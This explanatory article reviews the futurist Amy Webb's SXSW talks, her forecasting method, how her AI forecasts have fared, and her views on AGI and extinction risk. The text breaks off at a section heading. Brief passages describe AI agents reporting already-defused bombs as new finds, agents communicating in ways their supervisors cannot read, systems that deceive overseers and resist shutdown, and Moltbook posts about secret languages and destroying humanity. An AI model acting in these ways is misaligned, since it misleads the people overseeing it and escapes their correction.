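# Amy Webb's SXSW talks and public commentary on AI

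## Who is Amy Webb, and what are her SXSW talks?

Amy Webb is an American futurist who founded and runs a consulting firm that advises large companies and governments on planning for technological change. She reaches a wider public through a yearly talk at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival of technology, film and music held each March in Austin, Texas. For years she used the talk to launch her firm's annual report on technology trends. The session fills up, and the advertising executive Stephen Maher wrote in *Humans Still Rule... For Now* of queuing "the requisite two hours" to get into the 2026 edition.

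Webb started as a journalist at the Wall Street Journal and Newsweek. According to her company's published history, she founded Webbmedia Group in 2006 to prepare the news industry for the future. By 2016 the firm had clients well outside the media, and she renamed it the Future Today Institute. On 3 March 2025, five days before her SXSW talk that year, it became the Future Today Strategy Group (FTSG). In *Our Next Chapter*, Webb (2025) explained the new name by arguing that foresight risks becoming an intellectual exercise when it is cut off from a company's daily strategy.

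Since 2015 she has also taught an MBA course at New York University's Stern School of Business on strategic foresight, which uses data and scenarios to prepare an organisation for several possible futures. Her books include *The Signals Are Talking* (2016), which sets out her method, and *The Big Nine* (2019), about the nine companies she saw as steering AI. Despite that book and some twenty years of research, she said in Info-Tech Research Group's 2026 podcast *AI Convergence* that she would never claim to be an AI expert.

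### The business behind the talks

Webb is a consultant whose clients have included Fox Entertainment, Sony, Cisco, Pepsi and the US State Department, according to the trade magazine Dealerscope (2022). She said of the technology companies, "We work with most of them," in comments to Info-Tech Research Group, but she also criticised them there. She could not think of one that was planning properly for the long term, and she blamed greed and the flood of capital into AI.

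FTSG's *FAQ* warns prospective clients that organisations which fail to see and respond to what lies ahead "will not survive", then offers them keynote speakers, workshops and engagements lasting several months. Readers should know that the firm's forecasts of upheaval also give clients a reason to hire it, though this does not make the forecasts wrong.

Webb's client list also shapes her evidence, because much of her commentary on AI in business comes from conversations with executives. Fortune (2026) reported that one executive complained of "insta-decks", presentations that once took a week but now take a day, and that the same team now receives five times as many. In October 2026 she described the Fortune 500 as "pretty late to the party" on AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top futurist Amy Webb sees Fortune 500 firms suffering from 'learned helplessness'*). Such stories help show how a problem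 feels inside a company, but they are much less useful for judging how common it is. Webb herself told Info-Tech Research Group that the chief executives she meets are not a good statistical sample, because nearly all of them come to her for help with a long-term vision.

### How she builds a forecast

Webb described her ten-step method in an article for Harvard Business Review, a version of which the World Economic Forum (2024) published. Her team starts by gathering signals, or early signs of change, from research, experts and pattern-finding software. When many signals point the same way over time, the team identifies a trend, by which Webb means a lasting direction of change rather than a fad. The team scores each trend on its momentum, trajectory and potential to disrupt, using data such as market activity and regulatory shifts.

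Her favourite illustration of the difference between a trend and a fad comes from the first location-based phone apps. Foursquare, Gowalla and Scvngr gave users digital badges for "checking in" at bars and shops, and for a while the badges got all the attention. "Everybody got the trend wrong," she said in *Trends are not enough*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview from March 2026. The badges disappeared, but the location service underneath lasted, and developers built it into phones and social networks generally. The example is a good one, but she tells it with hindsight, and it is harder to tell the trend from the fad while the badges are still popular. FTSG describes the frameworks it uses for this as proprietary. Webb's article lists the factors in the score but gives no formula or weights, so an outsider cannot recompute one.

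After trends, Webb considers uncertainties, which no single company or government controls. She sorts them into social, technological, regulatory, environmental, economic, ethical and political categories, plus "wild cards". Her team then combines trends with uncertainties to form hypotheses about the future. One tool is a two-by-two matrix, which crosses two uncertainties to give four possible futures. Another is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with varying inputs to show the spread of results. The team uses the hypotheses to write scenarios, which are research-based narratives tailored to the person making the decision. The client tests its strengths and weaknesses against each scenario, chooses a strategy, carries it out, measures the results and repeats the process.

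One worked example in the article is about a bank. Two trends, smart home appliances and online marketplaces for spare computing power, lead to a scenario in which households earn money by renting out the idle processors in their televisions and washing machines. The bank's strategy is to become the trusted intermediary, securing the network and handling payments for a small fee. Each step is plausible, but Webb doesn't estimate how likely households are to do any of this, which the bank would presumably want to know before spending money.

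Webb describes her method more fully than she supports her claim that foresight benefits companies. She often cites Schibsted, a Norwegian media group that built a digital advertising business before the internet could destroy its print one. She disclosed in the 2024 article that her firm advises Schibsted, but not when she told the story to Masters of Scale. She dates Schibsted's foresight to the 1990s, a decade before her firm existed, so the example supports planning ahead in general more than her ten steps.

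### From trend report to funeral

The firm issued its first Tech Trends Report in 2008. Webb presented the 11th at SXSW in 2018, and Roberts (2018) credited it with more than six million views in *A Look Back*, an article for the festival's magazine. The 16th edition came out in 2023, when ChatGPT was getting the general public to talk about AI, and Webb spoke about what it would do to the internet. In 2024 her theme was a "technology supercycle" of AI, biotechnology and connected devices. By then, readers were downloading the report a million times a year, according to SXSW's *Amy Webb Launches 2024 Emerging Tech Trend Report* (2024). The 18th edition, in 2025, ran to 1,000 pages.

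Some technical terms recur in these talks. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content on request. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text to predict what comes next, and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI agent uses software tools to take a series of steps towards a goal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Webb contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which matches or beats a person at a single task; her examples are satellite navigation and anti-lock brakes.

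Webb did not release a 19th edition of her trend report. The festival advertised her session of 14 March 2026 as the usual launch, but it also promised a twist, gave the theme as "Creative Destruction" and recommended wearing black, according to the schedule entry preserved in SXSW for Agents' *Amy Webb Launches 2026 Emerging Tech Trend Report* (2025). Webb came on stage in a black cloak to funeral music and, as Maher recounts, declared the trend report dead. The media executive Monique Harris (2026) writes in *SXSW 2026 day four* that the University of Texas marching band stormed the stage midway through to unveil the report's replacement, the Convergence Outlook.

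Webb gave two reasons for ending the report. The practical one is that the world now moves too fast for a "gigantic static report", which she told Masters of Scale is "basically not relevant anymore" as soon as it appears. She had known when the 1,000-page edition came out that it would be the last. The other reason comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 described creative destruction, the process by which new products and firms continually displace old ones and remake the economy from within. Webb turns this description into advice in her letter introducing FTSG's *Convergence Outlook*, where she argues that the greatest threat to an organisation is its own refusal to destroy what used to work. She offers the report's funeral as proof that her firm follows this advice.

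Webb uses "convergence" to mean several trends and outside forces combining into something new that is hard to reverse. A convergence changes whole systems and shifts power and value from some players to others. One of her examples is the "post-search internet", in which people ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine. Her father-in-law, who is in his eighties, now does this on a phone made by Google. She says convergences happen all the time, but occasionally many arrive together in a "convergence cycle". She counts the Industrial Revolution, the years after the Second World War and the late 1990s as earlier cycles, and believes a new one has begun with AI at its base.

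FTSG lists seven conditions that make a cycle possible, including a sharp fall in the cost of building and testing things, and capital that concentrates quickly in new sectors. The last is that energy supply keeps up with demand, so that power systems can sustain rapid expansion "without immediate constraint". But in a later interview, Masters of Scale's *The deep AI shifts that will reshape our lives*, Webb called electric power "a binding constraint" on AI computing, and one of the Outlook's convergences, "compute shock", is about a shortage of infrastructure. By her own account, then, at least one condition seems not to hold, so the list works better as a description of past booms than as a test for the present one.

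The interviewer, AI entrepreneur Rana el Kaliouby, asked whether the Outlook was "just a rebrand" of the trend report. Webb answered that a trend tracks one thing and where it is heading, while a convergence crosses several domains and affects who will win and where power will concentrate. She said her firm still follows more than 1,000 trends as building blocks, but the Outlook itself is "pure analysis".

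The suspicion is still fair. AI Business' *SXSW ’23* (2023) reported that Webb was presenting "convergent trends" at SXSW three years earlier, and her ten steps of 2024 already combined trends with uncertainties. FTSG distributes the Outlook as it did the old report, as a download in exchange for the reader's contact details, and the Outlook will become outdated just as a trend report does. Each section now adds scenarios, decision frameworks and suggestions about what to pause or speed up to its forecasts. These additions make the Outlook a different product for executives, but it is hard to see them as a different way of looking at the future.

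### How far to trust the quotations

The festival's recordings are the best evidence of what Webb has said on stage. SXSW (2023) released that year's talk as audio, video of the 2024 talk is on the festival's website, and badge-holders could stream the 2025 talk from its programme page, SXSW's *Amy Webb Launches 2025 Emerging Tech Trend Report* (2025). Press reports add quotations and summaries, which are generally consistent but contain some errors. AI Business spells one of her coinages both "AIosmosis" and "AIsmosis" in one article. SXSW also makes an error when it quotes her as saying that the supercycle will change the "chorus of human history", which should be "course".

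Podcast transcripts need more care, because software produces them and nobody fully corrects them. The Info-Tech Research Group transcript renders Gowalla as "Google", which makes Webb appear to call Google extinct. It also renders agentic AI as "a genetic AI" and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "my book". Webb probably made other errors herself while speaking off the cuff. In the same conversation she said America's post-war share of world industrial output was more than half, while the Outlook gives "nearly half". Her written work is a safer source for figures and definitions.

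Her reputation calls for similar caution. The podcast's introduction credits her with turning strategic foresight into "a rigorous, data-driven discipline", but the same phrase appears in her biography on FTSG's website, so the praise almost certainly came from the firm.

### Does she make predictions?

Webb accepts that a scenario is a form of prediction, though some futurists insist that they never predict anything. In her article for the World Economic Forum, she wrote that telling a chief executive that a scenario is "a forecast, not a prediction" only makes the scenario seem irrelevant.

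Webb sometimes attaches probabilities and dates to her forecasts. Dealerscope reported that at SXSW in 2022 she gave a "catastrophic" scenario for AI in 2027 an 80 per cent chance and an "optimistic" one 20 per cent. For the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds, she put the odds at 70 to 30 by 2032. A year later, according to the BBC's *AI*, she again gave the good outcome for AI a 20 per cent chance, this time over ten years. In Capital Brief's *Futurist Amy Webb on AI, Big Tech*, an interview at SXSW Sydney, she expected the smartphone to die out by 2031.

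Anyone will be able to check the smartphone forecast, but the percentages are harder to score because each scenario combines several developments. The optimistic AI future of 2022 included labels on AI-made content, a ban on some biometric surveillance in public places and much better search. If search improves but the ban never comes, it is unclear which scenario has come true. The two probabilities also add up to 100%, so they don't allow for a mixed outcome. Neither Dealerscope nor the BBC reports how Webb arrived at the figures.

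Webb would probably reply that scoring forecasts misses their purpose. She wrote in 2024 that the goal is to refine what a company does, not to be right or wrong, and her firm's stated aim is to be "directionally right", which is a looser standard. She told Info-Tech Research Group that today's predictions are the best she can make but "could all be wrong. Five seconds from now", because new data will arrive. Revising a forecast when the facts change is good practice, but a client can't tell a timely revision from a mistake unless the forecaster also keeps the old version and compares it with what happened.

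## What has she forecast about AI, and how have the forecasts fared?

Webb's old forecasts can be compared with what happened because press reports and her firm's own documents preserve them. Since 2023 she has mostly been right about where AI products were heading but less reliable about why, and some of the research she cited on stage shows less than she told the audience.

### 2023: the internet starts "searching you"

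At SXSW, a little over three months after ChatGPT came out, Webb said the internet as people knew it was gone. According to AI Business, she described three versions of search. The first gave users blue links, the second added images and videos, and the third, just emerging, would be a continuous exchange of information, much like a conversation. She also said the internet would start searching its users. She called this AIsmosis, from "AI" and "osmosis", because data of every kind would seep into AI systems from every source. Her strangest example involved Google's work on "smell prints", which use sensor data to predict what a molecule is made of. Webb imagined someone entering an empty room and knowing who had been there.

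MediaCat's *SXSW* (2023) reports that Webb expected a two-year transition, after which generalist AI that handles text, images and sound would be everywhere, and any business that depends on people finding it online would need a new strategy. That was a good forecast. OpenAI announced GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, within days of her talk, and followed it in May 2024 with GPT-4o, which handles speech and vision in real time. The speed of these releases suggests that the technology was nearly ready when she spoke, so predicting it took less foresight than predicting its effect on businesses that depend on search.

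By 2026 that effect was a common theme at the festival. SXSW for Agents' *The Internet After Search* (2026), the programme entry for a session by Matthew Prince, describes AI systems that answer people directly while websites lose visitors and revenue. Prince runs Cloudflare, which handles a fifth of internet traffic. The Current's *SXSW 2026* (2026) listed "Search is dead" as its top trend. Yespress' *The Ask-and-Act Web* (2026), an unsigned compilation that deserves some caution, reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, up from 400 million a year earlier. It also cites the analytics firm Similarweb as finding that 69 per cent of searches end without a click. People increasingly get answers where they used to get links, as Webb expected. But people who don't click are still using search engines, and Google now puts AI answers at the top of its own results.

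When Webb described the "post-search internet" to Masters of Scale in 2026, she was largely restating her 2023 forecast as an observation, which is to her credit. She seems to have spent less time on it in her talk that year. The podcast Future Around & Find Out (2026) lists the talk's convergences as emotional outsourcing, unlimited labour and human augmentation.

The other half of AIsmosis, in which everything flows into AI automatically, has fared worse, partly because some data owners have started to charge for access or refuse it. Webb and her colleague Sam Jordan wrote in their 2024 paper *The Era of Living Intelligence* that lawsuits over copyrighted material were shrinking the pool of training data. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' websites.

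Webb's second theme in 2023 was "assistive computing", the use of AI as an everyday aid to thought, like paper or a calculator. "You will never think on your own again," she said, meaning it only partly as a warning. She criticised New York City's schools and JPMorgan for banning such tools. The schools dropped their ban two months later, and JPMorgan gave its staff its own AI assistant in 2024. She also expected the tools to get cheaper. A ChatGPT query then cost about two cents, seven times as much as a Google search. Webb and Jordan later wrote that the computing needed for a given quality of result was halving every eight months. If prices fell at the same rate, a query would cost a quarter of a cent after two years, slightly less than a Google search cost in 2023.

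Her social forecasts are harder to check, and two of them are for years that have not yet arrived. Design Week's *SXSW 2023* (2023) reported her warning that knowing how to use AI tools would be like being born rich, and that billions of people would lack the skills. The advertising agency Serviceplan (2023) described the bad outcome she thought likely by 2033, in which companies constantly scrape people's digital footprints and recommendations replace choice. She also gave even odds of a bad outcome for assistive computing by 2038.

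By 2026 she sounded less relaxed about AI as an aid to thought. She told Masters of Scale that she had sent a chatbot a photograph of herself to get advice on new glasses, and it replied that her heavy frames made her look "overly academic", which briefly shook her confidence. She also said that between 30 and 50 per cent of Americans had used ChatGPT for mental health, which would make an LLM the country's largest provider of mental healthcare. She named no study, and asking a chatbot about anxiety once is not the same as receiving care from it. The glasses story is better evidence for her worry, though it comes from only one person.

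#### The Midjourney test

The 2023 talk also included a small experiment with Midjourney, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. When Webb asked for a picture of a CEO, she got only men. She got only men again when she asked for the CEO of a mid-sized company, then of a startup, and finally of a tampon company.

Women ran about one in ten Fortune 500 companies at the time. Midjourney normally returns four pictures per prompt, so her four prompts would have given sixteen. A program that matched the real share would draw sixteen men in a row nearly one time in five (0.9 to the power of 16 is 0.185), so the first three prompts can't show that Midjourney exaggerated the imbalance. The last prompt is the most informative because a tampon company is where one would most expect a woman in charge, and Midjourney drew no women there either.

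Webb explained the result by saying that these tools can only reflect their data. Google's experience a year later suggests that developers can push a program away from its training data, though they may go too far. Google had tuned its Gemini chatbot to depict a range of people, and in February 2024 it stopped Gemini from drawing people after it produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers for users. Webb tested one product in one week of 2023, so she would have to repeat the test to learn about today's products.

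### 2024: from words to actions

The next year's theme was the "technology supercycle". According to Silicon Hills News, Webb argued that a single general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, drove each earlier boom, while three are now converging: AI, biotechnology and the network of connected devices she calls "connectables". Webb and Jordan define a supercycle as a sustained expansion in output, asset prices, employment and demand, and compare the present one to the period from 1982 to 2001.

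They first cite a 2.7 per cent rise in American productivity in a year, against a ten-year average of 1.5 per cent. They acknowledge that economists had other explanations, including inflation and layoffs, and one good year is weak evidence for a twenty-year boom. They also cite investment rounds such as the $142 million that EvolutionaryScale raised to design proteins with AI. AI has attracted a lot of capital since, but in Future Today Strategy Group's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI volume of the next trend report, Webb and Jordan warned that it was taking so much funding that little was left for traditional technology sectors. That looks more like one technology crowding out others than three reinforcing each other, though they did not say whether biotechnology was among the sectors losing funding.

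The most specific idea in the 2024 talk was the large action model (LAM). An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from the text so far. A LAM would predict the next action, based on a goal, the steps already completed and the current state of its surroundings, such as what is on a screen. Each action would change the surroundings, and the LAM would repeat the process until the job was done. If someone wanted a restaurant table, an LLM could draft the request, while a LAM could open the booking page, pick a time and submit the booking. Webb and Jordan expected people to have personal LAMs that shop and negotiate for them, and companies and governments to have their own. The advertising agency VML (2024) also expected LLMs to evolve into LAMs.

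Webb's own argument was that good text is running out, so models that rely on it will hit a ceiling. She said they need data on what people do, and that companies will therefore build devices to collect it. Wenneker, a production executive in the audience, came away expecting "a tsunami of wearables" (*Amy Webb*, 2024).

The shortage of text is real. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The claim that this shortage puts a ceiling on AI progress is weaker. Webb and Jordan's own 2025 report praises s1, a cheap model that reasons well, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington fine-tuned on just 1,000 worked examples. Much of the progress since has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems, often in mathematics or programming, and a computer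 checks the answers. Neither method requires data from a wristband.

Large action models (LAMs) also turned out not to need sensors. In the summary volume of its reports, *2025 Tech Trends Report*, Future Today Strategy Group wrote that they learn from "behavioral data captured by ubiquitous sensors". A panel on the same page lists the training data for Microsoft's LAM as 76,000 pairs of tasks and plans, plus 2,000 successful sequences of actions. *Large Action Models: From Inception to Implementation* (December 2024) describes that model, which Microsoft's researchers built to operate Word. They took its tasks from help pages, how-to articles and search queries, so the firm's own example of a LAM learned largely from text about software.

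Later agents took a similar route. OpenAI described the model behind Operator, its web-browsing agent of January 2025, as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning from reinforcement learning. It works from screenshots and uses a virtual mouse and keyboard. Developers taught language models to act, whereas Webb's firm wrote that action models were "eclipsing" language models and covered "computer-using agents" in a different chapter from LAMs. Webb was right that AI would move from conversation to action, which is what most of her clients needed to know, but a company that had bought sensors to prepare for it would have wasted its money.

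Behavioural data can help predict people's health. Erturk and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model on behavioural data from wearables. It predicted sleep well, and did better still when combined with raw sensor readings. But the model does not carry out tasks for people. Webb's argument also fits robots better than office software, since text alone can't teach a machine how hard to grip an egg.

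#### The devices

The firm's figures for connected devices are hard to reconcile. In December 2024 Webb and Jordan put the number at 16.6 billion at the end of 2023 and expected 37.5 billion within seven years, growth of about 12 per cent a year. Three months later the trend report forecast "more than 125 billion" by 2030, which would require growth of 33 per cent a year. The second figure may use a broader definition of a device, but the report gives neither a definition nor a source beside it.

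According to the Brazilian firm Aunica, Webb's connectables included the Rabbit R1, a pocket gadget whose maker advertised a large action model. Reviewers found that it did little a phone couldn't do. Humane's AI Pin, a clip-on assistant that went on sale for $699 in April 2024, did worse. HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million in February 2025, and the pins stopped working at the end of that month. The "face computers" Webb predicted have done better, or at least Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have, with two million pairs sold by early 2025. Webb had said that some of the new devices would seem odd or unnecessary until the market settled. That was a sensible caveat, but it also means that no single failed product could count as evidence against her forecast.

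Another forecast from that talk has received less attention but proved more accurate. Webb said AI would stop needing precise prompts and start working from broad concepts, which people would then refine with it step by step. People now commonly make software and pictures this way.

### 2025: living intelligence and agents that talk

Webb's theme for 2025 was "living intelligence", her name for systems that combine AI, advanced sensors and bioengineering to sense, learn and adapt. The three technologies are essentially those of the supercycle, now described as parts of one system. Her examples rarely contain all three. She told Masters of Scale about a Walmart shopping trolley that would read a customer's stress through the handle and summon a shop assistant. The trolley involved no bioengineering, and Walmart never deployed it.

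Computers made with living brain cells fit the name better. In 2021 Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, taught about a million human and mouse cells, grown on an array of electrodes, to play the video game Pong. Webb told SXSW in 2024 that such machines might be the future, and she correctly anticipated the first commercial ones, which she reported a year later. Webb and Jordan also hoped that biological computers would ease the shortage of AI chips within a decade, but so far nobody runs a chatbot on them.

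Elsewhere in the same paper, they carelessly wrote in December 2024 that printed human hearts would go into live pigs "this year." The Stanford team behind the project had announced it only in 2023 and had given itself five years.

Forecasts for the next few months are no safer. The 2025 AI volume listed a new Siri with generative AI as a key event for June, but Apple postponed it the day before Webb's talk. It also included a forecast that Nvidia could report record revenue in May unless cheap models reduced demand for chips. Nvidia did report a record, but the exception meant that the forecast could hardly have been wrong. The volume's larger forecast for the year was that agents would carry out complex processes instead of just assisting. Programmers had such agents by the end of 2025. Webb's remark in October 2026 that the Fortune 500 were late to AI suggests that other departments waited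 longer.

#### Agents that organised themselves

According to Silicon Hills News, Webb showed what agents might do together by describing experiments in which they spontaneously organised themselves, formed alliances and developed their own ways of communicating. *SXSW 2025* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives more detail, though Hamamoto wrote it with AI and it gives the wrong year for the talk. In one experiment, three agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie searched for bombs in a virtual building and reported some they had already defused as new finds. Hamamoto presents this as an unexpected strategy, but it could just as well have been a mistake.

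In the other, hundreds of agents traded, spread memes and drafted a constitution. This is probably *Project Sid* (2024), by the AI company Altera, which put from 10 to more than 1,000 agents into Minecraft. Altera built an architecture, PIANO, that lets each agent do several things at once, such as talking and moving, without contradicting itself. It then measured the agents' societies against benchmarks inspired by human history. The agents took on specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion.

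The division of labour supports what Webb said about agents organising themselves. "Spontaneously" is too strong for the rest, because Altera's researchers wrote the first tax law and planted the priests who spread the religion. They observed how agents respond to institutions that people give them. The agents also talked to one another in ordinary language. Altera called the results preliminary.

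#### Is DroidSpeak a language?

Webb's other example was Microsoft's DroidSpeak. She presented it as a non-human language that AI systems were adopting because it let them communicate three times faster than "clumsy, imprecise" human languages. But when Hamamoto retold the talk, he called Microsoft's language "Brainstorm" and said it increased processing capacity a hundredfold.

*DroidSpeak* (2024), by Yuhan Liu and colleagues, is about a different subject, how one LLM can reuse another's computations. When an LLM processes a text, each of its layers computes two sets of numbers for every word, called keys and values, which the model uses to produce its answer. Storing them in a "KV cache" saves computing them again. A second model continuing from the same text normally has to compute its own, but DroidSpeak lets it reuse most of the first model's cache and recompute only some layers. The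 researchers tested eight pairs of models on six datasets, covering question answering, summarisation and programming. DroidSpeak cut the delay before an answer by a factor of up to 3.1 and let a system handle up to four times as many requests, with almost no loss of quality.

The "three times faster" figure is real, but it is a maximum, and it measures how much repeated computation the second model avoids. Engineers, not an AI, designed DroidSpeak to save time on servers, and it has no vocabulary or grammar. The models share a half-processed copy of a text, and that text will often be in the human language that Webb called clumsy.

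She was closer to the truth about the direction of research. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the harder case of models that differ from each other, and it cites a paper on "model-to-model communication without text". If that work succeeds, people who supervise AI agents may no longer be able to read what the agents send each other. That would justify some of the alarm in Webb's talk, but DroidSpeak was a poor example of that risk.

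### The forecasts at a glance

| Forecast | Year | Checkable version | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search becomes a conversation | 2023 | Many people ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine | Happened, though search engines survive and now give AI answers too |
| AIsmosis | 2023 | Data of all kinds flows into AI automatically | Partly; lawsuits and blocked crawlers limit it |
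| Generalist AI | 2023 | AI that handles text, images and sound is widespread within two years | Happened on time |
| Technology supercycle | 2024 | AI, biotechnology and devices together drive a long boom | Too early to tell; AI has attracted huge investment |
| Large action models | 2024 | AI carries out tasks of many steps | Happened, but with language models |
| Hunger for sensor data | 2024 | Leading agents learn mainly from wearables and sensors | Did not happen |
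| Wave of AI devices | 2024 | New AI gadgets find a mass market | Mixed: smart glasses sell, the AI Pin is gone |
| Living intelligence | 2025 | Products combining AI, sensors and engineered biology are in common use | Not yet; a few early products exist |
| Non-human AI languages | 2025 | Agents in everyday use communicate without human language | Still research; most agents exchange text |

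## What does she say about AGI and human extinction?

Webb has said since 2023 that AI is on the path to AGI, but she regards much of the talk about AI killing everyone as a bid for attention. Yet her own book, *The Big Nine*, includes a scenario in which AI kills the population of the United States, and in 2026 she was still warning about engineered bioweapons. She worries more, though, that people will gradually stop making their own choices.

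### The three futures in *The Big Nine*

In the book, Webb follows AI over fifty years from narrow AI to AGI and then to superintelligence, which surpasses people altogether. She presents three scenarios, which differ in the decisions that governments and companies make. In the HuffPost interview *Is The Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?*, she explained that "optimistic" means people made the best decisions they could, not that life is wonderful. In the pragmatic scenario they keep to the status quo, and in the catastrophic one they see the evidence and choose badly anyway.

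ProSPER, a science policy group at Washington University in St. Louis, read the book in 2022 and summarised its three futures. In the optimistic future, the United States adopts a national AI strategy and forms an international alliance. As AI comes close to surpassing people, the alliance limits how fast AI can improve itself. In the pragmatic future, American companies put speed before safety and leave their systems open to attack, which China exploits to conquer the United States digitally.

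In Webb's catastrophic future, Americans depend on injectable, AI-controlled nanorobots for healthcare and live longer. The world's population passes ten billion while climate change makes land and resources scarce. China then builds a superintelligence that turns the nanorobots against the people carrying them. *THE BIG NINE*, a review from AI and Faith, quotes the purpose as "to exterminate the populations of America and our allies."

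The scenario describes genocide but not human extinction, because China and presumably the countries aligned with it survive. The machine's makers also keep control of it, and it does exactly what they built it to do. The scenario could still count as an existential risk, because that term also covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Webb calls the Chinese rule that follows "brutal, irreversible, and absolute".

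VentureBeat (2019) found that parts of the worst case sounded more like science fiction than an imaginable future. ProSPER's members objected that all three scenarios amount to a cold war between the United States and China. Webb gave no probabilities, and she told HuffPost that knowing how the future will turn out is mathematically impossible. But in the same interview she called the catastrophic version "more and more plausible", because China was coordinating its AI policy and other countries were not.

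### How close is AGI?

At SXSW in 2023, Webb called generalist AI a crucial step towards AGI and told the audience, "We are now on that path," according to AI Business. She did not say how long reaching AGI would take. In March 2026 she told Info-Tech Research Group that current tools can do what people do at "70%, maybe 80%". She seems to have meant the quality of the work, not the share of tasks, because she compared AI with offshoring, where companies accept somewhat worse work to save on salaries. A tool at 80 per cent would not meet her definition of AGI.

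Webb named no test behind the figure, and by late 2026 people could learn very little from a single percentage, because AI was producing mathematics that hardly any human could, while a large company couldn't get it to work in its offices. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, counts OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, among the year's breakthroughs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes great leaps within a year in AI's autonomy, its hacking ability and its capacity to speed up AI research. Yet Webb told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app*, that one of her clients had run 14 or 15 pilots of generative AI and agents by August 2026, and none had grown beyond a pilot.

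In March, Info-Tech Research Group host Geoff Nielson asked Webb whether the AI boom was a house of cards. "We just need time," she said, adding that people also need to make good decisions, and that investors and the hunger for predictions make it harder to be patient. In a November webinar for Deutsche Bank, she said the world is still at the beginning of a shift that could play out over decades, according to MacroBusiness' *The future of AI* (2026). She recalled that earlier bursts of enthusiasm, from the 1956 Dartmouth conference to the expert systems of the 1980s, ended in disappointment while the underlying technology kept developing.

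Webb was talking about how long a general-purpose technology takes to change an economy. AGI could arrive early in that process, so she wasn't forecasting that it is decades away. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the distinction more carefully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which can only go as fast as people and institutions change. They too expect the economic transformation to take decades.

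Companies' experience so far supports them. Lichtenberg cites a survey of 951 companies by the consultancy Bain, published in June 2026. Nearly 40 per cent of the companies that had measured their savings from AI had saved less than 10 per cent, although they had aimed for 11 to 20 per cent.

Elon Musk expects much faster change. In *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, Royle (2026) reports Musk's claim that by 2036 AI and robots will make goods so cheap that money won't matter. Royle also interviewed Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, who doubts that anyone can predict what comes next.

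The main disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. If it does, slow adoption by banks and retailers would not delay progress much, because only a few laboratories would need to use AI well. Webb told Masters of Scale that some AI technologies are "now self-improving in different ways", but she has not explained how this fits with a shift that takes decades.

### Her case against extinction talk

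Webb makes her fullest argument in the Info-Tech Research Group interview. She starts by saying that companies make hasty decisions because there is money at stake, and that people talk about AI in ever more apocalyptic terms because there is attention at stake. She asked "How much more dead can we be?" and said the threats people describe have grown so extreme that she can't see where they go next.

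Events six months later supported her point about attention. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Lambert explained this by saying that "fear sells", though he also thought Coxon had no idea what was coming.

She is less convincing when she complains about escalation. Royle notes that nearly a decade before ChatGPT, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end mankind. In 2023 the heads of several leading laboratories signed a Center for AI Safety statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. The most extreme warning, that AI could cause human extinction, was therefore already circulating three years before Webb complained, and the main change afterwards was that more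 people heard it.

A motive to exaggerate also doesn't make a claim false. The philosopher Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, shares Webb's suspicion and points out that alarming predictions can come from executives whose companies are about to go public. But Véliz also tells readers to ask what data and evidence support a prediction, which is what matters once the motives are known.

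#### Moltbook

Webb's main example of manufactured fear was Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. In one widely shared post, an agent proposed inventing a secret language that its human couldn't understand. Another was a manifesto on how to destroy humanity. Webb said most of this was "written by people for the purpose of gaining views", but she cited no evidence.

She was probably right about the posts that made the news. The security firm Wiz found in February 2026 that Moltbook had no way of checking whether an "agent" was really an AI, so people could post as one. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined the timing of posts, because agents left alone post at fairly regular intervals and human intervention disrupts that pattern. Li could not trace any of the viral episodes to a clearly autonomous agent. However, the method detects human influence and can't establish human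 authorship, since an owner might ask for a manifesto and leave the agent to write it.

Criticizing Moltbook still does little to rebut the concern about extinction. The researchers who hold that concern had it long before the site existed, and their reasons don't depend on what anyone posted there.

#### The fork

Webb then argued that how dangerous AI is depends on how people use it. A fork can kill if someone stabs a person in the neck with it, she said, but "otherwise it's just a fork." Narayanan and Kapoor make a better version of this argument in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A model that writes a polite business email has no information about whether the sender will attach malware, so they argue that much of the defence has to happen elsewhere, for example in email filters.

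The fork comparison covers only misuse, one of the dangers in the debate. Axios also lists systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist attempts to shut them down. Unlike a fork, AI agents can act without constant supervision, and companies sell them for that reason.

Webb's fork comparison doesn't show how much harm she thinks even misuse could cause. In the same month, she told Masters of Scale that programmable biology, which combines AI with the design of living things, could lead to "absolutely terrifying, lethal bioweapons". She said people who previously lacked the tools could make them. Axios lists biological weapons among the main routes to catastrophe that researchers fear, so Webb accepts part of their argument without using their terms. She did not say whether such a weapon could kill everyone.

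#### A diversion from leadership

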